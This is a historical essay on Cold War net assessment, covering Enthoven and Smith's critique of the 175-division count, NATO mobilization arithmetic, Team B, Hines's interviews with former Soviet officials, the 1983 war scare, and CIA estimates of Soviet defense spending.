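For years Western officials described the balance in Europe as 175 Soviet divisions against about 25 from NATO. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's systems analysis office, explained in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) why they came to distrust this comparison. The US Army formed roughly 16 divisions from about one million soldiers. The Soviet army had about two million, so by this count it had formed eleven times as many divisions from only twice as many soldiers.

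Part of the explanation was that a Soviet division was smaller than an American one and had far less support behind it. Many of the 175 were also far from ready to fight, because they had only a core of officers and soldiers and would need to call up reservists to fill the ranks. After allowing for these differences, Enthoven and Smith concluded that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were roughly equal on the ground.

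This suited McNamara, who wanted NATO to rely less on the early use of nuclear weapons. Allies who believed they could not hold out for a week without those weapons would have been hard to persuade. But the arithmetic about two million soldiers was sound, whatever his motives.

Careful counting was enough for Enthoven and Smith to discredit the figure of 175 divisions, but it was not net assessment in Marshall's later sense. Marshall had written in 1966 that studies of this type, which compared how alternative forces would perform in particular wars, were the most sophisticated estimates of military power then available, though he thought they still left out too much.

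### Trends

The office's weighted score for ground forces showed the balance moving toward the Pact, from 1.5 to 1 in its favor in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. A snapshot of rough equality in the 1960s could not show this trend. Because the score changed by less than 2 percent a year, someone who wrote a new report on the balance every January could reasonably have concluded each time that little had changed.

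Analysts can also make too much of a trend. If the ratio had kept growing at the same pace for another 20 years, it would have reached about 2.6 to 1 in 1997, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. Analysts could not tell from the ratio whether the Soviet Union could keep paying for its army or holding its alliance together. Watts accepts that the trend on the ground was moving against NATO, but thinks it is far from obvious what that meant for deterring an attack.

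Trends outside Central Europe mattered too. By Watts's figures, the United States had 35 times as many intercontinental bombers and missile launchers as the Soviet Union in 1956. By 1970 it had slightly fewer than the Soviet Union, though they carried 2.7 times as many warheads. NATO had long counted on American nuclear superiority to make up for its weakness on the ground. As that superiority shrank, the same tanks in East Germany became more worrying. Marshall told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in 1976 that officials had not generally appreciated the loss of this advantage.

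### Asymmetries

Most of the extra work in a fuller assessment is studying the differences between the sides. Time is a good difference to start with, because neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact kept its whole army ready at the border.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Pact has the equivalent of 50 divisions ready and NATO has 35. Once mobilization starts, the Pact adds four a day and NATO adds three, each for ten days. If both start on the same day, the Pact's advantage stays at about 1.4 to 1. If NATO starts five days late, because its governments are still arguing about whether the Pact is preparing for war or holding an exercise, the advantage reaches 2 to 1. If NATO starts ten days late, it reaches about 2.6 to 1. In all three cases the Pact ends up with 90 divisions and NATO with 65, so a table of total forces would not show the effect of the delay.

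The Pact would also have chosen where to attack. Suppose NATO spreads its 35 divisions evenly over seven sectors, and the Pact matches them in five sectors and concentrates everything else in the other two. With 50 divisions, the Pact would have 2.5 to 1 in those two sectors. With 70, which is what it has after five days without a NATO response, it would have 4.5 to 1. A traditional military rule holds that an attacker needs a local advantage of three to one. By that rule, the attack should fail with 50 divisions but succeed if NATO hesitates for five days. The rule is crude, as defenders have often won against worse odds and lost against better ones, but the example shows why the overall ratio is a poor guide.

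Terrain limits what the attacker can do with this 4.5 to 1 advantage. Hills, forests and rivers cover much of the old border between the two Germanys, and large armored forces had only a few good routes through them, such as the Fulda Gap northeast of Frankfurt. The plain farther north was more open but had many towns. Only so many tanks can use a road at once, so some of the attacking force would have spent the first battle waiting in line, where NATO aircraft could bomb it.

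Soviet reinforcements would have come overland through Poland, while American ones had to cross the Atlantic. The United States reduced this disadvantage by storing tanks and other heavy equipment in Europe, so that soldiers could fly over and collect it. The Dutch had to hold a sector of the West German front but kept most of their troops in the Netherlands. NATO armies also put more people into supply and repair than the Pact did. These people seem wasted if strength is measured in divisions, but they would have been very valuable in a war that lasted for months, though of little use in one that ended in a week.

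Training is harder to count, and Watts's best figures come from air combat. From December 1971 to January 1973, American and North Vietnamese aircraft fought 112 engagements in which somebody lost a plane. In 67, the losing crew did not know it was under attack until it was hit, and in another 24 it found out too late to do much. In a 1977 trial over Nevada, American pilots flew mock battles ranging from one against one to four against four. The number of aircraft accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the short-term variation in results, and most of the rest depended on what the pilots did.

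These were small fights, and the Nevada trial's analysts thought numbers still counted in the long run. But the results suggest that a comparison of NATO and Pact air forces should consider how pilots trained and how well radar controllers could warn them, as well as how many fighters each side owned.

Doctrine affects how much each of these differences matters. An army that expects to win quickly can manage with limited supplies but needs surprise and speed, while one that plans to hold its ground needs warning and reserves. The Warsaw Pact had built its forces for a fast offensive, so comparing its tanks with NATO's was less useful than asking whether NATO could slow the offensive long enough for the Pact's shortages to matter.

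### Uncertainties, and what to do with them

Some of the most important questions had no good answer. Marshall had warned in 1966 against simply adding up an alliance's forces, because its members train and equip their troops differently and may have different aims in a war. He thought predicting how alliances would behave was far beyond what analysts could do.

This was true of both alliances. Soviet forces had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, so a Soviet general might have wondered how hard Czechoslovak soldiers would fight for him, or whether trains would keep running through Poland. NATO could not be sure what France would do, since France had left the alliance's military command in 1966. An assessor who leaves Polish divisions out of the count as unreliable ought to ask whether Belgian divisions are reliable too.

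Marshall's format called for the assessor to list such uncertainties openly, whereas a worst-case analyst would settle them by assuming that the Poles fight well and the Belgians do not. Assessors then used scenarios and war games to explore the uncertainties. In a typical game, as Skypek describes it, one team plays each side and a third acts as referee. The players might start with a surprise attack one day and a month-long crisis the next. A game can show which assumption changes the outcome most, but it can't predict what would happen in a real war.

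With the invented figures above and a five-day delay, three more NATO divisions at the front would lower the Pact's peak advantage from 2 to 1 to about 1.84 to 1. Starting to mobilize two days sooner, with no new divisions, would lower it to about 1.77 to 1. On these numbers, slow decision-making by its governments is NATO's worst problem.

A net assessment should end with this sort of finding. The assessor might report that NATO would be most vulnerable during the days when the Pact had begun to mobilize and NATO had not. The assessor might also identify an opportunity in the Pact's dependence on a few supply routes through countries that did not much like the Soviet Union, but would not recommend a particular missile to attack those routes. Marshall wanted the diagnosis kept separate from the remedy, and an office with no program to sell probably also found it easier to deliver bad news.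 In practice diagnosis and remedy are hard to separate, because anyone who reads that the rival depends on a few railway lines will think of attacking them.

### The argument over NATO's chances

Scholars debated this balance in the journal *International Security* during the 1980s. John Mearsheimer argued in *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe* (1982) that NATO could probably stop a fast armored attack. Such an attack had few good routes, NATO could defend them densely, and he thought Soviet commanders were too rigid for the improvisation a rapid breakthrough requires. His argument depended on NATO mobilizing soon after the Pact did.

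Barry Posen reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984/85). He built a model that accounted for losses, the speed of the attacker's advance, reinforcements and air support. NATO did badly mainly when he set the uncertain assumptions in the Pact's favor, which he thought the pessimists were doing without admitting it.

Both men had gone far beyond counting divisions, but Cohen, who had been a military assistant to Marshall, thought they still left out too much. His *Toward Better Net Assessment* (1988) attacked Mearsheimer, Posen and other optimists, invoking Marshall's method. Skypek cites the article as a warning against relying too heavily on the size and placement of forces. Cohen wanted more attention to history and politics, including how the Soviet military planned to use surprise and whether NATO's governments would act on ambiguous warning.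 He thought NATO's prospects looked worse when these were taken into account.

Mearsheimer and Posen replied in 1989 that Cohen had misrepresented their work and had not produced a full assessment of his own. The second point is a good one. If Posen assumes that NATO starts mobilizing a few days late, a critic can change the delay to ten days and see what happens, whereas Cohen's belief that democracies dither is much harder to dispute. But Cohen may well have been right, and clear equations do not make a model that assumes a prompt decision more accurate.

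The estimate of NATO's chances had by then changed direction twice. The count of 175 divisions made NATO's position look hopeless. It looked much better after Enthoven and Smith checked how many of those divisions were ready to fight, and worse again after Cohen added politics and surprise. A net assessment can therefore reveal weaknesses on one's own side that no count of the enemy would show. People who expect it to be reassuring often have Enthoven and Smith's correction in mind. Taking politics into account can also improve the estimate, as it might have if Cohen's critics had asked how many Czechoslovak soldiers would desert.

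Eisenhower had experienced something similar. In January 1956 his Net Evaluation Subcommittee reported on two imagined nuclear wars. Afterward he wrote in his diary that the American economy would collapse for at least six months to a year, and that about 65 percent of the population would need medical care, most of which would be unavailable. A count of launchers would have reassured him, since the United States then had its 35 to 1 advantage, but the subcommittee had studied what the weapons would do to American cities.

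### Judgment without a formula

Marshall refused to turn the method into a set of rules. He compared writing an assessment to writing a doctoral dissertation, in which the author has to find something new to say and work out how to say it. According to Watts, many of Marshall's staff found the lack of rules frustrating. But there is a good reason not to have them, since the important factor in one contest may be irrelevant in another.

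A net assessment depends heavily on which measures the assessor chooses. Watts gives the example of November 1942, when German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping. Many people then and later believed that Germany had almost cut Britain's supply line across the Atlantic, but Watts thinks the evidence does not support them. The monthly tonnage was accurate, but it was a poor measure of whether Britain could keep fighting, and it did little to explain why the Allies would win. He concludes that there is no general rule for choosing the right measure.

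Bracken compares net assessors to Wall Street investors, who all have roughly the same information about companies, though some make much more money from it. He means this as praise for good judgment, but the comparison is less flattering to net assessment than he intends, because investors find out fairly soon whether they were right. Even after years of results, it can be hard to tell a skilled investor from a lucky one, and Marshall's office had far fewer results to go on.

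Assessors also did not always have the same information. Bracken writes that RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s because nobody had told them that the engines of the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers were so unreliable that few of the planes could have reached the United States. A handful of intelligence officials knew this but could not discuss it. Information about one's own side can be just as hard to get. Skypek reports that the military services were not always eager to give civilians material that made American forces look bad, and that some of the Pentagon's data were imprecise or out of date. An assessor who gets good intelligence on the enemy's problems but only favorable summaries from his own army will produce a lopsided comparison.

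Skypek notes that net assessment has no textbooks and that people learn it more by apprenticeship than by study. Schutte describes a loyal circle of Marshall's former colleagues who call themselves members of "St. Andrew's Prep." The lack of textbooks and the reliance on apprenticeship make it hard for anyone outside the circle to check an assessment by repeating it.

The war in Central Europe never came, which is consistent with both the optimists' view that NATO's defenses were strong enough to deter an attack and the pessimists' view that the Soviet Union never tried. NATO could test some parts of an assessment in peacetime, such as how long a reserve division took to fill its ranks and reach the border, but it could not realistically test whether a dozen governments would give the order to mobilize in time.

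## Estimating how the rival sees the balance

A Soviet leader considering an attack on NATO would have had to judge how quickly its governments would mobilize. He might have attacked an alliance that was ready to move at once because he expected it to delay, or been deterred by a slow one because he expected a prompt response. Washington could not have learned which he expected from its own calculation of the balance.

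The same problem arose with nuclear weapons. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) puts the Soviet force in 1975 at 1,572 intercontinental missiles, over 500 more than the United States had. Despite this lead, Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed a scientific committee for the Soviet missile forces, was not confident. He calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union would be able to launch only 2 percent of its missiles, or 30 out of 1,500, and he blamed its fragile communications. The missile forces' research institute put the figure at 10 percent. A worst-case analyst would probably have assumed that the lead in missiles made Soviet leaders confident.

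Kalashnikov described these calculations after the Cold War to John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares what such officials told him with what Americans had believed at the time. A government that expects an attack to leave it with 30 missiles has a strong reason to fire first if it thinks one is coming. Analysts who counted its missiles would have thought it bold, but the greater danger may have been that it would panic.

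### What the evidence can show

Soviet officers wrote a great deal about war, much of it for one another. An Afghan colonel who attended the Soviet General Staff's academy from 1973 to 1975 copied out many of its lectures and gave them to the US government in 1981. The lecturers were training senior officers, so they were probably not trying to fool Americans. Hines found that the lectures expressed little confidence that anyone could win a nuclear war, but they also made clear that Soviet forces would fight one if deterrence failed. An American could have quoted them as evidence that the Soviets were cautious or that they were preparing for nuclear war.

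Doctrine also had to keep up morale. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modeled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, told Hines that ideology required an official belief in victory. But in June 1968 the director of the leading missile research institute presented the defense minister and others with modeling results showing that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Officials suppressed some later studies and softened others, for example by assuming that more American warheads would fail or miss. A spy who stole a softened study would have learned what the General Staff was willing to put on paper rather than what its best analysts thought.

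Exercises are useful evidence if an observer knows what the players assumed. In the early 1990s some analysts read East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises and concluded that the Pact had planned to strike first with nuclear weapons. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, reject this reading. In the exercises, NATO was already preparing a nuclear attack and the Pact tried to strike before NATO could launch. The distinction matters for judging what Soviet leaders wanted, but in a crisis a false warning of a NATO attack could still have led to a Pact first strike.

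Budgets are harder to fake than doctrine. The Soviet Union kept spending heavily on air defense after missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat, which suggests a deep fear of attack from the air. It could also mean that the air defense service was good at defending its budget. Defectors and émigrés can sometimes say which explanation is right, because they know who argued with whom. But they may tell their hosts what the hosts want to hear, and their knowledge goes out of date.

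### Explaining forces by the organizations that own them

In 1955 American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge. They assumed it would follow the American example, although it had no comparable tradition of long-range bombing. The Soviets never built that fleet. Loftus and Marshall thought forecasters could avoid such mistakes by asking which organization would own a weapon and what that organization's habits and past experience were.

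Much of their work was classified, but Balzer outlines it. The Soviet army controlled the strategic missiles at first, and it cared much less than the US Air Force about hitting targets on another continent. Air defense was a separate service with a leading position in the Soviet military, and the German invasion of 1941 had left leaders determined to protect their territory. An analyst who knew this would have expected many air defenses, many missiles that could reach Western Europe, and few that could reach America. The Soviet Union had roughly this mix until the mid-1960s.

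A single rational planner might have made the same choices, however. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was a poor weapon, and shorter-range missiles were easier to build for a country with limited money and experience. When better designs became available, the Soviet Union built them by the hundreds. By then it also had a separate missile service, which had strong reasons to ask for them. Loftus and Marshall's approach therefore explains the slow start better than the rapid buildup that followed. James Schlesinger, their colleague at RAND, concluded from their work that the Soviet defense establishment consisted of "sluggish organisms." An analyst who took that description too literally in 1965 would have underestimated the missile force the Soviet Union had by 1970.

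Schlesinger also thought each country prepared for a repeat of its own worst experience. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor and rushed to close bomber and missile gaps that turned out not to exist. Soviet planners remembered June 1941 and expected another attack from Western Europe, this time with American help.

As Secretary of Defense, Schlesinger asked Marshall to study what the Soviets noticed about American forces and which of those forces they rated highly. Marshall later recalled that the idea was to do more of whatever impressed them. So his office studied Soviet perceptions partly to change them, because knowing what Soviet leaders feared would show the United States how to frighten them.

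### The correlation of forces

Soviet leaders called the overall balance the "correlation of forces." In its broad sense, the term covered economics, alliances and political movements as well as armies. A Soviet leader could therefore believe that the balance had moved in his favor because an American ally had a revolution, even if neither side had added any weapons.

Military planners also used the term for a calculated ratio between two forces, but some had little faith in the result. General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, told Hines that if war were just arithmetic, the side with twice as many weapons could ask the other to surrender. In a real war, he said, a side with a 3-to-1 advantage could still lose.

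Soviet planners combined the number, explosive power and accuracy of nuclear weapons into one measure. They estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. While American officials worried about the growing number of Soviet missiles, Soviet planners worried about the accuracy of American missiles. They expected such changes to continue, so they did not believe that equal forces would stay equal for long.

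The two countries even disagreed about what it meant to destroy a missile silo. American planners wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see. Soviet planners counted a silo as destroyed if its missile could not be launched within a few hours, for example because the silo door had jammed or the guidance system was out of alignment. In the mid-1960s the General Staff tested silos containing real missiles by setting off conventional explosives in the ground around them. In some kinds of ground, a shock from a kilometer away could push a whole silo three meters out of the earth. Tsygichko, who took part, concluded that a nuclear explosion at ground level within a kilometer would very probably disable a silo. One warhead could typically disable two silos if they were less than two kilometers apart.

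The choice of standard greatly changes the estimated result of an attack. Suppose a warhead typically misses by one kilometer. The formula from the Minuteman example then gives it a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo if an explosion within one kilometer is close enough, but only a 16 percent chance if the explosion must be within half a kilometer. With one warhead aimed at each of 1,000 silos, about 500 missiles would survive by the first standard and about 840 by the second.

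Soviet satellite photographs showed American missile silos fairly close together, with covers that looked weak. The General Staff assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and knew these silos would not survive an attack, so it concluded that the United States must be planning to fire first. For the next two decades, Soviet officials routinely called American land-based missiles first-strike weapons. Their photographs were accurate and their reasoning was careful, but they had assumed that Americans measured damage the same way they did. American forecasters had made the same kind of mistake about Soviet factories.

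### Team B

Team B, the outside panel that criticized the CIA in 1976, accused the agency of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. George H. W. Bush, the director of central intelligence, had given the panel access to secret evidence so that it could write a competing estimate. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, and its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. They acknowledged in their report that officials had picked people known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

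Pipes and his colleagues did much of what a net assessor would recommend. They thought the official estimates relied too much on technical data about weapons and paid too little attention to Soviet ideas about using them. From those ideas they concluded that Soviet leaders believed that "nuclear war could be fought and won," wanted as much strategic superiority as they could get, and saw nuclear weapons as a means of coercion.

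Hines's interviews support part of Team B's view. Former Soviet officials admitted that their country had been trying to get ahead of the United States, not just catch up. Team B was also right that Soviet leaders thought the nuclear balance was unstable and saw no contradiction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one.

It was wrong about the most frightening point, because the officers whom Hines interviewed did not expect a victory worth having and did not think their political leaders did either. Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, heard that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 percent of Soviet industry. Officers then asked him to press a button to retaliate. He turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked his defense minister several times whether this was really only an exercise. Danilevich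 said the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he himself left the General Staff in 1990.

Team B's weapons forecasts were closer to ordinary worst-case assessment. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the panel, found that it had expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as there were. The panel also had no evidence that the Soviet Union had found a way to detect submarines without listening for them. It suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system was already in use, so no observation could have reassured the panel.

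A more careful reader of Soviet doctrine could still reach an alarming conclusion. In *Soviet Strategic Conduct and the Prospects for Stability*, a 1980 report for the US Air Force, Benjamin Lambeth of RAND argued that Soviet planners believed they could achieve a recognizable victory in a nuclear war. But he also criticized conservatives for contrasting American "deterrence" with Soviet "war fighting." In his view, the Soviets were following the old maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. Lambeth explains in the preface that he meant the report to highlight the disturbing side of Soviet conduct, and that he was writing a companion study on the doubts that might restrain Soviet planners. That was a reasonable way to divide the work, but an official who read only the first report would have had an incomplete assessment.

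### What Soviet officials said afterward

Marshall's office later paid BDM, a Pentagon contractor, to check what Americans had believed about Soviet intentions. The resulting study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), contains interviews with 22 former Soviet officers, officials and analysts and seven Americans, including Marshall. The Soviet group included a former chief of the General Staff, commanders from the missile forces, weapons designers, Communist Party staff and people like Tsygichko who had built the models. Hines, who also used this research in his doctoral thesis, asked people the same questions where he could and tried to interview them separately. Some needed three or four years of meetings before they trusted him enough to be useful.

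Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They pointed to its accurate missiles with multiple warheads, NATO's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and the Pershing II, a missile based in West Germany that would have given Moscow very little warning. Having more missiles than the Americans did not make them feel safe. Burr and Savranskaya note that this fear had some basis, because American war plans consistently included an option to attack first if intelligence showed a Soviet attack was coming.

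American specialists had understood much of this. Most of them thought the Soviet Union wanted to avoid nuclear war, and Hines agrees. He blames a small but sometimes influential group for the belief that the Soviets were willing to start one and expected to win.

Some of the Americans' mistakes were reassuring. In the 1960s Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and two or three more to attach the warhead, so Soviet planners doubted that they could retaliate at all. They planned to strike as soon as they saw an American attack coming. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute, so leaders could choose to wait, but the military apparently never gave up the option of going first. Burr and Savranskaya note that American officials came to consider such a strike unlikely. In a crisis, that belief could have led them to take steps that provoked one. A more accurate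 estimate would have shifted their concern from Soviet ambition toward Soviet fear of an American attack.

American analysts also misunderstood who was ordering the weapons. They had inferred Soviet aims from Soviet hardware, assuming the generals had asked for it. The interviewees said the defense industry often decided how much to build and kept production lines open whether or not the military wanted the weapons. At one point under Brezhnev, it was developing 12 types of intercontinental missile. One general thought the military had been "taken over by the enemy" when Dmitrii Ustinov, who had spent his career running arms production, became defense minister in 1976.

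This extends Loftus and Marshall's approach by explaining Soviet forces through the interests of factories as well as armed services. But Marshall made clear in a September 1995 memorandum that he was not entirely satisfied with the study, and Burr and Savranskaya infer that he doubted its claims about industry.

If Hines is right about industry, American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet buildup. This supports Colin Gray's criticism of the action-reaction account more than it supports McNamara. Technology was a partial exception. Soviet designers copied American multiple-warhead missiles, and they built a space shuttle because they wrongly believed the American one was a military system.

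These interviews have weaknesses. Retired generals had a motive to say that they had never wanted a war and that someone else had bought too many missiles. Some memories were wrong or at least doubtful. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked for the Party's defense industry department, insisted that the American MX missile dated from the mid-1960s, although the program began in the 1970s. The interviewees also contradicted one another about whether the Soviet Union deployed Dead Hand, a system designed to launch its missiles automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Hines could not check much of this against documents, because the Soviet archives for the years after 1963 were almost entirely closed to him. He also relied heavily on Danilevich, who gave seven of the interviews printed in the thesis.

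### The war scare of 1983

In 1980 officials in the Carter administration leaked the main points of a new directive on nuclear targets. They hoped to strengthen deterrence by showing Soviet leaders that the United States could destroy what those leaders valued most, including their hold on power. But Hines's interviewees took it as a plan to wipe out the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack.

The Soviets also made worst-case assessments. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a program called RYaN, which ordered officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, officers sent them without believing them, and Moscow then took the reports as confirmation.

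Relations became much worse in 1983. President Reagan announced a program to defend the United States against missiles, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and NATO prepared to deploy the Pershing II. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

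American intelligence agencies reviewed these events in 1984 and concluded that Soviet leaders had not expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reexamined the evidence in 1990 and found that the agencies had been much too confident. Its members thought that at least some Soviet leaders might have been truly afraid. They wrote that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger." The government kept their review secret until 2015.

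Some historians think the board was wrong. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYaN was barely operating in 1983 and that Soviet bloc intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014) lists five of Hines's interviews with Danilevich. Danilevich remembered 1983 as tense but said nobody in the General Staff had thought an attack was imminent. He suspected the KGB had exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military matters.

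Both sides may be partly right. Soviet leaders could have feared an American attack in general, and air commanders could have taken precautions, without anyone believing this exercise was about to become a war. The evidence for general fear is fairly strong, since it comes from many people and fits Soviet spending. The evidence that the world came close to nuclear war that November is much weaker.

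### Fear or ambition

A frightened government would buy bunkers, air defenses and large numbers of missiles, but so would a government planning to win a nuclear war. Suppose an analyst initially considers fear and ambition equally likely explanations of Soviet behavior. If an ambitious government would build bunkers 95 percent of the time and a frightened one 90 percent of the time, finding bunkers raises the chance of ambition only from 50 to 51 percent. Suppose the analyst then learns that the political leaders avoid nuclear exercises. If a frightened leadership would do that 60 percent of the time and an ambitious one 20 percent of the time, the chance of ambition falls to about a quarter. These percentages are invented, but they show why Team B could collect a lot of evidence of Soviet preparations without learning much about Soviet aims.

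Studying the rival's view is most likely to correct a worst-case estimate when it leads analysts to evidence of the second kind. Loftus and Marshall's account of Soviet organizations implied that the Soviet Union would have few intercontinental missiles and many aimed at Europe. Analysts could later check this by using satellites to count both. When analysts have no such evidence, they may rely on the most alarming sentence in a military textbook. They are then assuming the worst about the rival's beliefs instead of its weapons, and the resulting estimate can be harder to correct because beliefs cannot be observed directly.

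Others can also use a careful analyst's assessment in ways the analyst did not intend. In the early 1980s Hines tried to persuade his colleagues that Soviet commanders did not take the use of nuclear weapons lightly by stressing how well they had prepared to fight without them. Some officials took this to mean that the Soviet Union was getting ready to start a conventional war in Europe, which he did not believe. He realized this only when he saw others using his arguments to portray Soviet leaders as reckless.

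Officials who agree that a rival is afraid can still disagree about what to do. Schlesinger wanted weapons that would exploit Soviet fears and get Moscow to spend more on defending itself. On November 18, 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States ought to tell them it had no intention of attacking. The first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany within a week of that entry.

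## Estimating what the rivalry costs the rival

Schlesinger wanted Moscow to spend more on defending itself, but that would do the Soviet Union much harm only if it had little to spare. A table of missiles and divisions could not show whether it did. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet military and space spending that year at about $56 billion, roughly what the United States spent apart from the Vietnam War. The Soviet economy was less than half the size of the American one, so this spending took more than twice as large a share of national output.

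Marshall distinguished the questions of "size" and "burden" in a letter and paper he sent to a congressional committee from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975). Size concerns how the two countries' efforts compare now, while burden concerns how long each can sustain its effort, which matters more over the decades that a net assessment covers. If two rivals have identical armies but one spends 5 percent of its output on its army and the other spends 20 percent, the second has much less room to expand.

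The two questions also require different prices. The CIA compared sizes by estimating what the Soviet forces would cost the United States in dollars, but to estimate the burden it needed to know what they cost the Soviet Union in rubles. *Many Burdens of Defense*, a CIA article, gives two figures then in use, about 8 percent of Soviet output in ruble prices and 11 percent in dollar prices. The dollar figure is higher partly because Soviet conscripts earned very little, so their army looks expensive at American wages. If Congress gave American soldiers a raise, the dollar cost of the Soviet army would rise too, although nothing in the Soviet Union had changed. Marshall therefore thought that percentages based on dollar prices could show nothing about the burden.

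### Pricing the forces

The military burden is military spending as a share of national output:

military burden = sum over all items of (quantity × price) / national output

Western analysts could not isolate military spending in the published Soviet budget, so the CIA built its own total from the forces it could observe, an approach analysts call the building-block method. The total included spending on weapons, soldiers, fuel, construction and research. Kerlin's *Military-Economic Estimating*, a 1960s article in the CIA's journal, explains how the method worked.

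Analysts gave American manufacturers the specifications of a Soviet weapon and asked what they would charge to build it. They then asked the manufacturers to work out the cost in rubles, using Soviet materials and factories. Dividing the ruble price by the dollar price gave a ruble-dollar ratio. The CIA could not do this for thousands of items, so it worked out one ratio for each broad category of weapon and applied it to everything in the category. Analysts also accounted for factories becoming more efficient with practice, which makes the thousandth aircraft cheaper than the tenth. They estimated research costs separately, from published Soviet figures on science, because they could not tie them to particular weapons.

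In an invented example, the Soviet Union builds 2,000 tanks in a year that would cost $500,000 each in the United States, or $1 billion in total. The tanks cost 400 million rubles if the ratio is 0.4 rubles to the dollar, and 800 million if it is 0.8.

Errors in these ratios could matter more than errors in counting. Kerlin admits that the CIA overlooked the entire output of one aircraft factory, Plant No. 30, from 1960 to 1965. The error totaled about 0.1 billion rubles, compared with estimated Soviet military and space spending of 20.4 billion in 1967 alone. A ratio that was wrong by half would have affected the estimate for every weapon in its category. Kerlin was not very worried about this because she thought changes in the burden mattered more than its level, and a consistent method would show the changes even if all the prices were somewhat wrong. That is a good defense of the trend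 estimates, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know whether the Soviet Union is spending 7 percent of its output on defense or 14.

### The 1976 revision

Until the mid-1970s the CIA thought that defense took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet output. This low figure depended on a belief that Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient. Then CIA analysts found ship cost data in unclassified Soviet publications. The data implied that the hulls and machinery of large Soviet warships had cost more than twice as many rubles as the agency had estimated. Marshall told the committee that other new intelligence suggested total Soviet defense spending in several years had been about double the CIA's figures. Some of the gap came from activities the CIA had left out, but he did not think those could explain most of it.

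*Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (Long 2018) recounts that in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending to 11 to 13 percent of GNP. The CIA had mainly corrected its prices, not found more Soviet forces. Helms had put spending for 1967 at 20.4 billion rubles, while the CIA's 1978 report *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending: Trends and Prospects* put it at 35 to 40 billion for the same year. The two totals use different prices and don't cover exactly the same activities, but growth in Soviet forces can't explain the difference, because both totals are for 1967.

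The revised figures also showed that the burden had hardly changed between 1967 and 1977, because spending had grown by 4 to 5 percent a year and the economy had grown at about the same rate. Defense took about a third of the output of the machinery industries, leaving fewer machines for civilian factories.

### Marshall's higher figure

Marshall had told the committee in September 1975 that the true figure was more likely between 10 and 20 percent. Part of his argument was about prices. He had heard, for example, that plants making both military and civilian goods divided their overhead according to how much labor each line used. If a plant had 100 million rubles of overhead, and its military line used 30 percent of the workers but 70 percent of the machines, it would charge only 30 million to the military line. The civilian goods would then appear to cost more than they did.

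He also thought the CIA was leaving out some costs. The Soviet Union had put some civilian factories in remote places to help them survive a war, which made them more expensive to build and supply. It ran a large program of military training for young people before they were drafted, with 75,000 to 100,000 instructors, and paid for much of it outside the defense budget. Its forces in East Asia, many of them on the Chinese border, cost at least 50 percent more than similar forces elsewhere because they were far from their suppliers and the climate was harsh. A recent review had also found about 600,000 military personnel whom earlier estimates had missed. The military got the best scientists and materials, and Soviet prices only partly reflected how much civilian industry lost as a result.

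Many of these costs are real but hard to divide between military and civilian purposes. A factory might be in Siberia to protect it from bombers or to be near coal, and a teenager who learned to drive in a military program could later drive a civilian truck. Counting all such costs would give a worst-case figure, while counting none would understate the burden. Marshall's range was wide because he didn't know how much of these costs to include.

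Marshall's criticism made him unpopular at the CIA, or at least made him seem so. The CIA's *Meeting with Staff Members from Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1977) records that a visitor from the committee had thought of him as the agency's "principal antagonist." A CIA official replied that the Defense Department would naturally like higher estimates but strongly supported the building-block method. Both sides accepted the method but disagreed about its inputs.

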